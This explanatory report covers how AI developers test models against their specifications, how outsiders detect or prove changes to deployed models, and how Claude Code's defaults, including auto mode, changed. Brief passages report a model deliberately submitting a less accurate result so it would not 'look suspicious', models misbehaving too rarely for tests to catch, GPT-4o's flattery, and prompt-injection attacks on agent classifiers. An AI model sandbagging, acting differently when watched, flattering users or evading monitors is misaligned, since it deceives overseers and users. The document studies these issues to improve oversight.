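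A model used as a judge may also favor its own answers or those of related models. GPT-5 Thinking graded OpenAI's test and also received the highest score, ahead of a later model. It may have been the best model, but regrading the same answers with another company's model would help test that. Rhodes and Singer used Claude Opus 4.5 as their main judge and had models from Google and OpenAI regrade some of the answers. One model's overall score varied by as much as 22 points depending on the judge, and GPT-4o's violation rate on OpenAI's firm rules ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the Claude models gained little from having a Claude judge.

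Anthropic tested for favoritism more directly when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had its models score identical transcripts labeled as coming from either Claude or another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it was told the transcripts came from Claude. Scores from the larger Opus 4.5 and 4.6 shifted by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Favoritism therefore seems to depend on which model is the judge, and developers could publish this check along with their scores.

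Grading errors also make real changes harder to detect. Suppose a judge fails 5% of good answers and passes 20% of bad ones. A fall in true adherence from 98% to 95% would then appear as a fall from 93.5% to about 91.3%, and detecting it would take about 2,180 answers per version instead of the 585 needed with an error-free judge.

### Rules that conflict

Sometimes no answer can comply with a specification. Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases by generating more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. They measured how far twelve models' answers diverged, then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five violated the spec in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed little and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

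When all five models fail to find a permitted response, the researchers take this as a sign of faults in the spec, because the models try different approaches and should find such a response if one exists. Their examples include requests for risky information that might serve legitimate research. Refusing could violate the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering could violate the safety rules.

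In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) argue that behavior is indirect evidence of inconsistencies in a specification. Models may disagree because of differences in training or ability, and a contradiction stays hidden if they all resolve it the same way. The researchers instead extracted 405 rules from the text of OpenAI's Model Spec, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had a model look for situations in which two of them could not both hold. The model reported 13 candidate contradictions, and the researchers confirmed five by hand.

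In one of the five cases, a user gives the model code that contains a syntax error and asks it to add comments and return only the code. Under one rule, the model shouldn't change anything it wasn't asked to change, but under another, code should normally run. Whatever the model does, a critic can cite the rule it broke and OpenAI can cite the other in its defense. According to Xie and colleagues, OpenAI responded positively and began discussing the five cases internally.

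Vague rules cause the opposite problem, in which very different answers all comply. Zhang and colleagues describe a user in danger who asks how to build a weapon for self-defense. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some didn't, but the judges rated every answer compliant. An update that removed the helpful suggestions would not change the adherence score.

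### Long conversations and models that suspect a test

Most of these tests use a single prompt or a short exchange. Chan points out that very long sessions can weaken a model's safeguards, and Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. A model could pass every short test of the self-harm guidance and still fail a user like him. Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations and adversarial prompts, but simulating months of a person's life is hard, and the number of possible conversations grows with every turn.

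A model may also behave differently when it expects someone to check its work. Anthropic reviewed a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Mythos Preview's dangerous capabilities. In one, the model had gained access to the correct answers but submitted a less accurate result because a nearly perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was one case in a test of ability, not of adherence to the constitution, but a model that adjusts its work for an imagined reviewer could do the same in an adherence test.

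Anthropic also tests whether its models can deliberately take an action at a very low rate. A model that can do this could misbehave a few times across millions of conversations, and it would probably never do so during a test before release. A larger test would help only if the model didn't recognize it as a test, so developers also need to check what their models do in real use.

### Regular reports on adherence

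Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes that developers publish three kinds of evidence:

- **Test results before release.** For each behavior in the spec, the system card would give a result or explain why there is none. Broad rules would be broken down, so that "be honest" has separate results for lying and for expressing uncertainty.
- **Results after release.** Developers would measure adherence in real use, in a way that protects users' privacy, and publish regular reports or a live dashboard.
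- **A list of serious violations.** Each entry would cover what happened, how severe it was, how the developer investigated it, what it fixed and what it changed to prevent a repeat. The spec could link each rule to its incidents.

He also wants developers to describe how they try to make a model follow its specification, including what level of adherence they aim for and whether a named employee is responsible for it. If a company later departed from that process without a good reason, outsiders would have some evidence of poor effort, even if the test scores looked fine.

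The proposal would address several gaps in current testing. Results from real use would cover long conversations and could reveal violations too rare to show up in a test before release. An incident list would help show whether a bad answer was a fluke or part of a pattern. Developers already publish some of this information, such as OpenAI's test and Anthropic's monitoring figures, but they choose what to publish and when.

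Chan concedes that outsiders might be unable to verify the reports, and that developers could misrepresent their results or make honest mistakes. The most important details, such as how a company generates its training data, may be too commercially sensitive to publish, and disclosing what it monitors could help attackers avoid detection. Different developers' scores may not be comparable even for rules with the same name. A low score might mean only that a behavior is hard to instill. A company that had secretly trained a model to favor someone's interests would be unlikely to mention it in the spec, so perfect adherence would not rule out such training.

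He also doubts that readers could learn much from a figure of 95% adherence, or from the difference between 95% and 98%. A large enough sample can show that such a difference is real, but not whether it matters. In a test of 585 answers, the difference is about 18 extra failures, which could be 18 overlong refusals or 18 replies that encouraged self-harm. To let users know which, developers would have to publish the failures, or at least sort them by rule and severity.

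## Detecting and proving changes to a deployed model

An adherence score describes the version tested. If the developer later changes that version, the score may no longer apply, and customers may not know about the change because the product usually keeps its name. Outsiders can look for changes by comparing a service's answers over time, but they need the developer's cooperation to prove what is running.

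### How a service changes under one name

Companies that run models can change a service without renaming it in several ways:

- They can point an alias to a newer snapshot.
- They can replace the weights, usually after more training.
- They can compress the model. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with less precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly alters its answers.
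- They can route some requests to a different model.
- They can edit the system prompt.
- They can retire the model and move its users to a successor.

Agent defaults can change too, as they did in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in 2026. Some changes are accidental, and a developer can't announce those until it notices them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

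### What API customers and chat users can hold fixed

OpenAI documents model version changes in its *Changelog* for API customers. On January 13, 2026, the company moved the alias for a small voice model, gpt-realtime-mini, to a snapshot dated December 15, and named the October snapshot for anyone who still needed it. Customers who used the alias got a new model without changing their code, while those who had pinned the October snapshot by writing its full dated name into their software were unaffected.

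OpenAI promises less stability for chat-latest, an alias for a model currently in ChatGPT. It recommends other models for commercial products and warns that it will update chat-latest regularly. After introducing the alias in May 2026, OpenAI announced four updates by early October and named no older snapshot to return to. In June the alias pointed to the latest of ChatGPT's Instant models, but by August it pointed to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers.

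A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the models processed images and advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations. In February, it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software that runs it, and stated that the weights were the same. Without that statement, customers who noticed the speedup might have suspected that OpenAI had switched to a smaller model.

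Developers eventually shut down even pinned snapshots. In April 2026 OpenAI gave API customers three months' notice that it would shut down two research models, including their dated snapshots. In August it gave six months' notice for four transcription models.

ChatGPT users can choose among the models their plan offers, but they can't choose a dated version of one. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. OpenAI's release notes often describe an update only as an improvement in style or quality, so users can't tell from them which behaviors have changed.

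Developers sometimes announce a change only after making it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third, Extended, which is meant for questions where accuracy matters more than speed. It restored Extended 25 days later, and the release note explaining the changes and the repair is dated that day.

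### GPT-4o's flattery and other incidents

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The release note mentioned better decisions about when to save memories and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. Users soon complained that the model praised and agreed with almost anything they wrote. Four days after the release, OpenAI withdrew the update because of "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)". The company later acknowledged that its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged the behavior.

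Users caught this quickly because the flattery was obvious. They had less chance of noticing a change to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI said it was withdrawing an o4-mini snapshot deployed less than a week earlier, because its automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. The release notes had no entry for the original deployment, so anyone relying on them learned of the update only when OpenAI undid it.

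In 2025 OpenAI also began using a router, software that picks a model for each request, to send sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models. From October 3 it sent them to an updated GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, so people who had chosen GPT-4o could get answers from a different model. OpenAI had a good safety reason and had described the routing in a blog post. It also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but this helps only people who think to ask.

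GPT-4o's retirement shows why it is hard to prove that a developer broke a vague promise of notice. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after protests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13, with no change to API access for the time being. Because Altman hadn't specified a number of days, nobody could prove that 15 days broke the promise. That May, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3.

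Requiring developers to keep old models available forever would be a bad solution. Old models take up computing capacity and keep their known faults, and GPT-4o was the model Adam Raine had used. But these problems don't justify giving users two weeks' notice instead of three months'.

xAI's Grok went through three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received answers shaped by a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. In February the added instruction told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI responded by publishing its prompts. The antisemitic comments followed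 in July, after a change that Chan describes as unauthorized and xAI as a bad update. Publishing the prompts had not prevented another failure, and it gave users no way to check that the published prompt was the one in use.

### The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 got worse

Most changes are less obvious than Grok's, and finding them takes measurement. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely read attempt, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks and reported that performance fell sharply on some. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

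TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) describes a flaw that Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found in the mathematics test. The test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Neither version of GPT-4 was working out the answer. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and scored close to 100%, while the June version almost always guessed "composite" and scored close to zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor used 500 composite numbers instead, the decline disappeared.

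Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) raised a similar objection to the coding test. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had counted code as a failure if it would not run exactly as the model returned it. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, so even correct code could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that the model had begun to respond differently to certain prompts.

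For customers, that distinction may not matter much. Software that runs a model's code automatically will crash on unexpected formatting, however good the code is. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point themselves in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*: people work hard to find prompts that suit their task, and a change in behavior can make those prompts useless. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought the missing release notes might be the more important problem, because nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes in undocumented ways.

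The dispute showed that a benchmark score can change for reasons unrelated to ability. A test for changes to a model should therefore compare the model's answers directly and estimate how often chance alone would produce the observed difference.

### How a two-sample test works

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test. It takes answers from two endpoints, which are addresses where software can send requests to a model, and estimates whether both sets could have come from the same source. The endpoints can be two companies hosting the same model, or one service in March and again in June. The steps are as follows:

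1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from each endpoint, or 250 from each in all.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are.
4. Pool all 500 answers, shuffle the labels that show which endpoint each came from, and measure the distance again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
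5. Count how often a shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two answers from endpoint P, y and y′ are two answers from endpoint Q to the same prompt, and E is the average. The function k measures similarity. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step.

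Suppose two answers from P match at 20 positions on average, two answers from Q match at 22, and an answer from P matches an answer from Q at 15. The squared discrepancy is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If P and Q were the same model, answers would match across endpoints as often as within one, and the squared discrepancy would be close to zero. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles gave a value of 12 or more, the p-value would be 0.012, below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the tester would conclude that the endpoints differ.

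Shuffling works because the labels are arbitrary if the endpoints are identical. Gao and colleagues mostly used a more powerful alternative that draws many extra samples from the reference model, but they found the same trends with shuffling, which needs no extra samples. To check for change over time, a customer has to collect the first set of samples before the change happens.

The test caught models that had been quantized or watermarked (altered to leave a statistical trace in their text) in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a false-alarm rate between 4% and 7%. Detection rates varied widely. The test always caught eight-bit quantization in Meta's Llama 3 70B, but caught it only 6% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, no better than the false-alarm rate. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't changed.

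In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One version hosted by Perplexity differed from Meta's original about as much as a different model would. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said that no audited company saw the results before publication.

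A difference doesn't show whether the host compressed the model or, for example, implemented a setting incorrectly. Hosts can also defeat the test by changing only some answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. OpenAI's routing of distressed users would be even harder to detect this way, because the test's Wikipedia fragments would never trigger it.

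### Watching a service every hour

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues estimate that running Gao's test every hour for a year would cost about $146 at GPT-4.1's prices, while their own method would cost 14 cents. Their method sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, along with log probabilities, which indicate the probability the model assigned to each of the leading candidates for that token. Further training or compression usually alters all the model's weights, which shifts these probabilities even for a meaningless prompt.

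The researchers tested their method on 290 altered versions of five small models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, it would rank the altered one as more suspicious 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao's test.

They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year if it ran hourly, so the researchers reported a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that its pinned snapshots stay fixed.

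Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier ones, xAI and the hosting company Fireworks did not reply. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method gives customers a date and a good reason to ask about a change, but companies can still decline to answer.

Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints that the researchers could reach returned log probabilities, so the group's 2026 method, led by Chauvin and Lalanne, uses only text. It sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so the model should always output the most likely token. But when two tokens are almost tied, tiny numerical differences on the server determine which one appears. Even a small change to the weights tends to break the tie, and one of the two outputs stops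 appearing. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year, and the method was nearly as accurate as using log probabilities.

The researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry about Together AI redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. A customer who had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and received the new one.

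Neither of these cheap methods works on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to API customers in September 2026 without log probabilities or an adjustable temperature. Customers can still run Gao's test at the default settings, but it costs more. Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold log probabilities, because researchers have used them to recover proprietary details of a model's design. A company could also evade detection by recognizing the monitoring prompts and using the original model to answer only those.

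People who use a model only through an app have a harder time detecting changes to it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically see a fixed interface and can't control the sampling, while many verification methods require access they don't have.

### Telling a swapped model from an honest setting

Recent audits have focused on companies that sell access to other developers' models, since these companies can save money by serving something cheaper. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not sell them. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed an identity check based on how the model answered selected prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly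 through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers.

The researchers note that a lower score shows only that the reseller's service doesn't behave like the official one. A close match with another model supports a claim of substitution, but can't prove it beyond doubt or show that the reseller intended to deceive. Anyone bringing a legal complaint will need to be just as careful about what the evidence proves.

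False accusations are a danger because honest companies run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties, and system prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged a different underlying model in 78% of trials and a small change in temperature in only 8%.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to allow for all such honest variations. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely that model would be to produce each of the service's answers. An honest change of settings tends to shift these scores together, so the auditor corrects for the common shift and then counts the answers that still look unusually unlikely. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

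With 200 requests costing less than 16 cents, this audit wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the audit never detected it. After the researchers calibrated Gao's test and a rank-based test from 2025 to tolerate the same honest variations, neither test detected any substitution at the 10% rate.

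The audit needs a local copy of the advertised model, so it can check a company that hosts open-weight models but can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has replaced one of its own closed models.

### Proving what is running

Statistical tests give probabilities, and a determined company can evade them. Cryptography can give much firmer evidence if the developer agrees to supply it.

| Technique | What it proves | What it leaves open |
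|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A file is identical to one the developer committed to earlier | Whether that file answers users' requests |
| Signed attestation from secure hardware | A particular machine loaded particular software, weights or prompt | Whether the hardware itself is secure |
| Public log of released software | Everyone sees the same history of versions | Whether a given server runs a listed version |
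| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | A particular answer came from the committed weights | Whether the developer gave the model the right instructions |

A hash is a fingerprint of a file, like the one GitHub computes for each version of the Model Spec. Nobody can work backward from a model's hash to its weights, so even a developer with a closed model can publish one. Hashes would help in disputes such as the Raine case, where it is unclear what shaped the model on a given day. If OpenAI had published a dated hash for every version of GPT-4o, a court-appointed expert could check whether the file OpenAI handed over was the one it had released.

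Attestation connects the hash to a running service. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the server's operator can't secretly alter. The hardware computes hashes of what it has loaded and signs them with a key its manufacturer built in. The user's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones. The encrypted connection must also end inside the attested machine, because otherwise a company could attest one server and answer from another.

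Cai and colleagues measured how much a secure environment slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the secure environment reduced total output by less than 3% and delayed the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. Busy services are closer to the 64-request case, so the slowdown looks modest, although a test on one processor can't show how much attestation would slow a frontier model spread across many. Customers must still trust the hardware manufacturer, and unless outsiders can inspect the software that runs the model, its hash will be of little use to them.

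Chan suggests using attestation to show that the system prompt in production matches the published one. xAI published Grok's prompts without this proof. With attestation, an unauthorized edit would change the prompt's hash, and anyone checking it would see the mismatch at once, even if nobody at the company had noticed the edit.

A developer can also keep a public history of its releases by entering the hash of each one in a log. Entries can be added but not deleted, and outsiders keep copies, so the developer can't show an auditor one list of versions and its users another. Apple uses this approach for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. It publishes the software for researchers to inspect, and the devices won't send data to a server unless the server can attest that it runs software in the log.

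Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust special hardware. The developer produces a mathematical proof that a given answer results from running the committed weights on a given input, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took several minutes to produce each proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. If a proof took three minutes, a service with a million requests a day would need about 2,080 machines running continuously to produce them. Auditors could reduce the computation by demanding proofs for a small random sample of answers, provided the developer couldn't predict which answers they would choose. For now, of the two methods, only attestation could plausibly be applied to every request at a large service.

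All of these techniques check whether a model is the one its developer says it is, but that model can still behave badly. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT users. Perfect attestation would have confirmed that they were talking to the version OpenAI meant to release, but it would not have stopped the flattery. Similarly, a developer can publish and attest a system prompt that contains a terrible instruction.

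Proof that a deployed system is unchanged is still useful to anyone who tests its behavior. As long as the hashes of the weights, prompt and software stay the same, earlier adherence results still describe the system that people are using. When a hash changes, testers know the day from which they need to retest, and the developer can no longer deny that the system changed.

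## Default settings in AI agents

In spring 2026, Anthropic lowered the default for how long Claude Code, its coding agent, reasons before it acts. This was one of the most disputed changes of the year, but hourly monitoring of Anthropic's API would have missed it because the weights and the API stayed the same.

### What the defaults control

Permission settings determine when an agent must ask the user for approval. Anthropic documents these settings for Claude Code on a single page. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews those actions instead of the user. The same page covers some defaults for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent. For example, the classifier blocks browser actions that could send cookies or passwords to another site.

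Other settings limit what an agent can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default when it runs on a user's computer, and it can write only inside the active workspace. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles, and the one that allows the most access has "danger" in its name. Codex stores a user's choices in a local settings file.

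An effort setting controls how long Claude reasons. The default can differ between models, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists medium as the default for that model. Memory defaults determine how much of its earlier work an agent can still see, and retention defaults determine how long the record lasts. Claude Code deletes conversation history from the user's machine after 30 days unless the user changes the period. A developer's privacy terms determine whether it trains on those sessions.

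Anthropic announces many changes to these settings in a changelog, a weekly digest and, for the largest changes, a blog post. These announcements are easy to miss. When Anthropic raised the default effort on April 7, 2026, the change was one of 25 entries for that day's release in Claude Code's changelog.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 23, 2026, traces weeks of complaints to three changes.

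The first change was to the default effort, which Anthropic had set to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. For some users, the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4 the company lowered the default to medium, which in its tests was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It says it explained the reason in a dialog in the product. The change was at the top of the release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, with instructions for reversing it.

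Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium effort. Anthropic then restored high effort as the default, calling the March decision to lower it "the wrong tradeoff".

The postmortem dates this reversal to April 7, but the changelog entry for that day covers only Team, Enterprise, API-key and cloud-platform users. Anthropic's weekly digest lists the return to high effort for subscribers on the individual Pro and Max plans in the week of April 20. These subscribers apparently waited about two weeks longer than the postmortem implies.

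Users had no setting to reverse the other two changes. On March 26 Anthropic began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude continued working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug probably also used up customers' usage limits faster. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

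On April 16 Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of evaluations then included one that showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. The changelog entries for March 26 and April 16 mention neither the clearing of old reasoning nor the length limit.

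### Complaints and remedies

The most widely shared complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it. The lower default can't explain all of this, because she dated the shift from late February, before the default was lowered. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a Microsoft research manager who had set effort to the maximum and still got sloppy work.

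Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied to Laurenzo on Hacker News as bcherny. He thought the reasoning that seemed to be missing in her analysis was probably only hidden, since a separate update had stopped displaying it. He also wrote that one of the team's principles is "to avoid changing settings on users' behalf", and that it had used a dialog because it considered this change important enough for an exception. Another user answered that he hadn't known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result. Nolan reported that Pro subscribers using the desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could not change the default effort.

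Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power, which the company denied to Axios (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*). After the postmortem, Fortune (2026) reported that users had felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses and that several said they had canceled their subscriptions. Subscribers later sued the company.

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on April 23. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of tests on each model before any change to the system prompt, and to introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less intelligent. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. These measures should help the company catch its own mistakes, but none commits it to telling users before a default changes. One commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted at least to be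 told when the system prompt had changed.

### Why most people keep the default

Research on defaults long predates AI agents. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would donate their organs. When they had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. When they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, though it varied widely. Defaults tended to work better when people saw them as recommendations. Users of an agent have good reason to see its defaults that way, since the developer knows the model better than they do.

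The fact that most Claude Code users stayed on medium effort is therefore weak evidence that they preferred it. Complaints are skewed too, because people with the hardest tasks have the most to complain about. Anthropic could have learned more by copying the third version of the experiment and asking a sample of users to choose an effort level with none preselected.

Users abandon a default that keeps interrupting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without asking. Users get no such reminder to change a default that makes an agent think less or ask less. Developers should therefore take more care to announce a switch to such a default.

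### From asking first to auto mode

Anthropic loosened Claude Code's main permission default over about five months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode launches as an optional preview |
| July 10 | Auto mode becomes available to all Claude Code users |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces that it will become the default |
| August 14 | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
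| October 22 | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps from the following week |

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the existing practice of asking about every command and file edit "a safe default" and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By late 2026, new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, except for organizations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law.

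Anthropic also tightened some defaults in this period. In June, Claude Code began asking permission before writing files that can run code, even when users had chosen to accept edits automatically. In July, it stopped moving on by default when a user left one of its questions unanswered.

Anthropic argues for auto mode on the grounds that people had stopped reading the prompts. Users approved 97% of them, but most were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, which might explain some of the gap between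 them and auto mode, but hardly all of it.

Results from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

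Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that endless approvals don't keep people safe, but he wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step. In a separate pilot with the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode's classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it, down from 12% before improvements.

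Even if auto mode is safer on average, it gives a model the authority to approve actions that used to wait for a person. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorized it to do, and OpenAI's Model Spec similarly refers to an agreed scope of autonomy. Permission defaults help determine what counts as authorized, so Anthropic could widen Claude's authority by changing a default, without editing the constitution. A test of whether Claude follows the constitution would show no violation.

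Users can narrow the scope again by telling Claude, for example, not to publish any code until they have reviewed it. The classifier treats this instruction as a reason to block publishing. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that set it. Users who want a guarantee have to write a rule in their settings.

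Anthropic handled this change better than the one in March. It gave a week's notice, and users who had set a different mode kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. This protected only people who had recorded a choice. Someone who liked being asked, and had never touched the setting because Claude Code already asked, was notified and then moved to the new default.

### Rules for changing a default

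Developers could commit to four rules, each of which has a cost.

Advance notice would give people time to lock in the setting they want before a default changes. It would also delay improvements, so users whose screens seemed to freeze in February would have waited longer for relief. Security fixes that tighten a default would need an exemption. People would stop reading notices if they got too many, so developers should keep them for changes that affect quality, cost or authority.

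If existing users had kept the old setting and only new customers had started on medium, the programmer on Hacker News would not have lost a day. But the developer would have to support and test more combinations. Anthropic's three changes affected different groups at different times, which made the faults harder to recognize, and permanent differences between users would add to that problem. Old settings can also be worse. If Anthropic's safety results hold up, leaving everyone in Manual mode would have given them weaker protection. A setting also may not carry over to a new model, since medium effort on Opus 5.5 may not mean the same amount of reasoning as on Opus 4.6.

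Fresh consent is most important when a developer widens an agent's authority, because the agent could delete or leak something before the user notices the new default. Developers could ask for it whenever an action that previously waited for a person can now run without one. Auto mode clearly meets this condition. Users do seem to consider larger questions that come up less often. They approve 97% of prompts, but Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they may not approve a new default automatically. The company already asks users who had chosen another mode whether they want to switch. Asking everyone, with no answer selected in advance, would add one question per user and somewhat reduce adoption.

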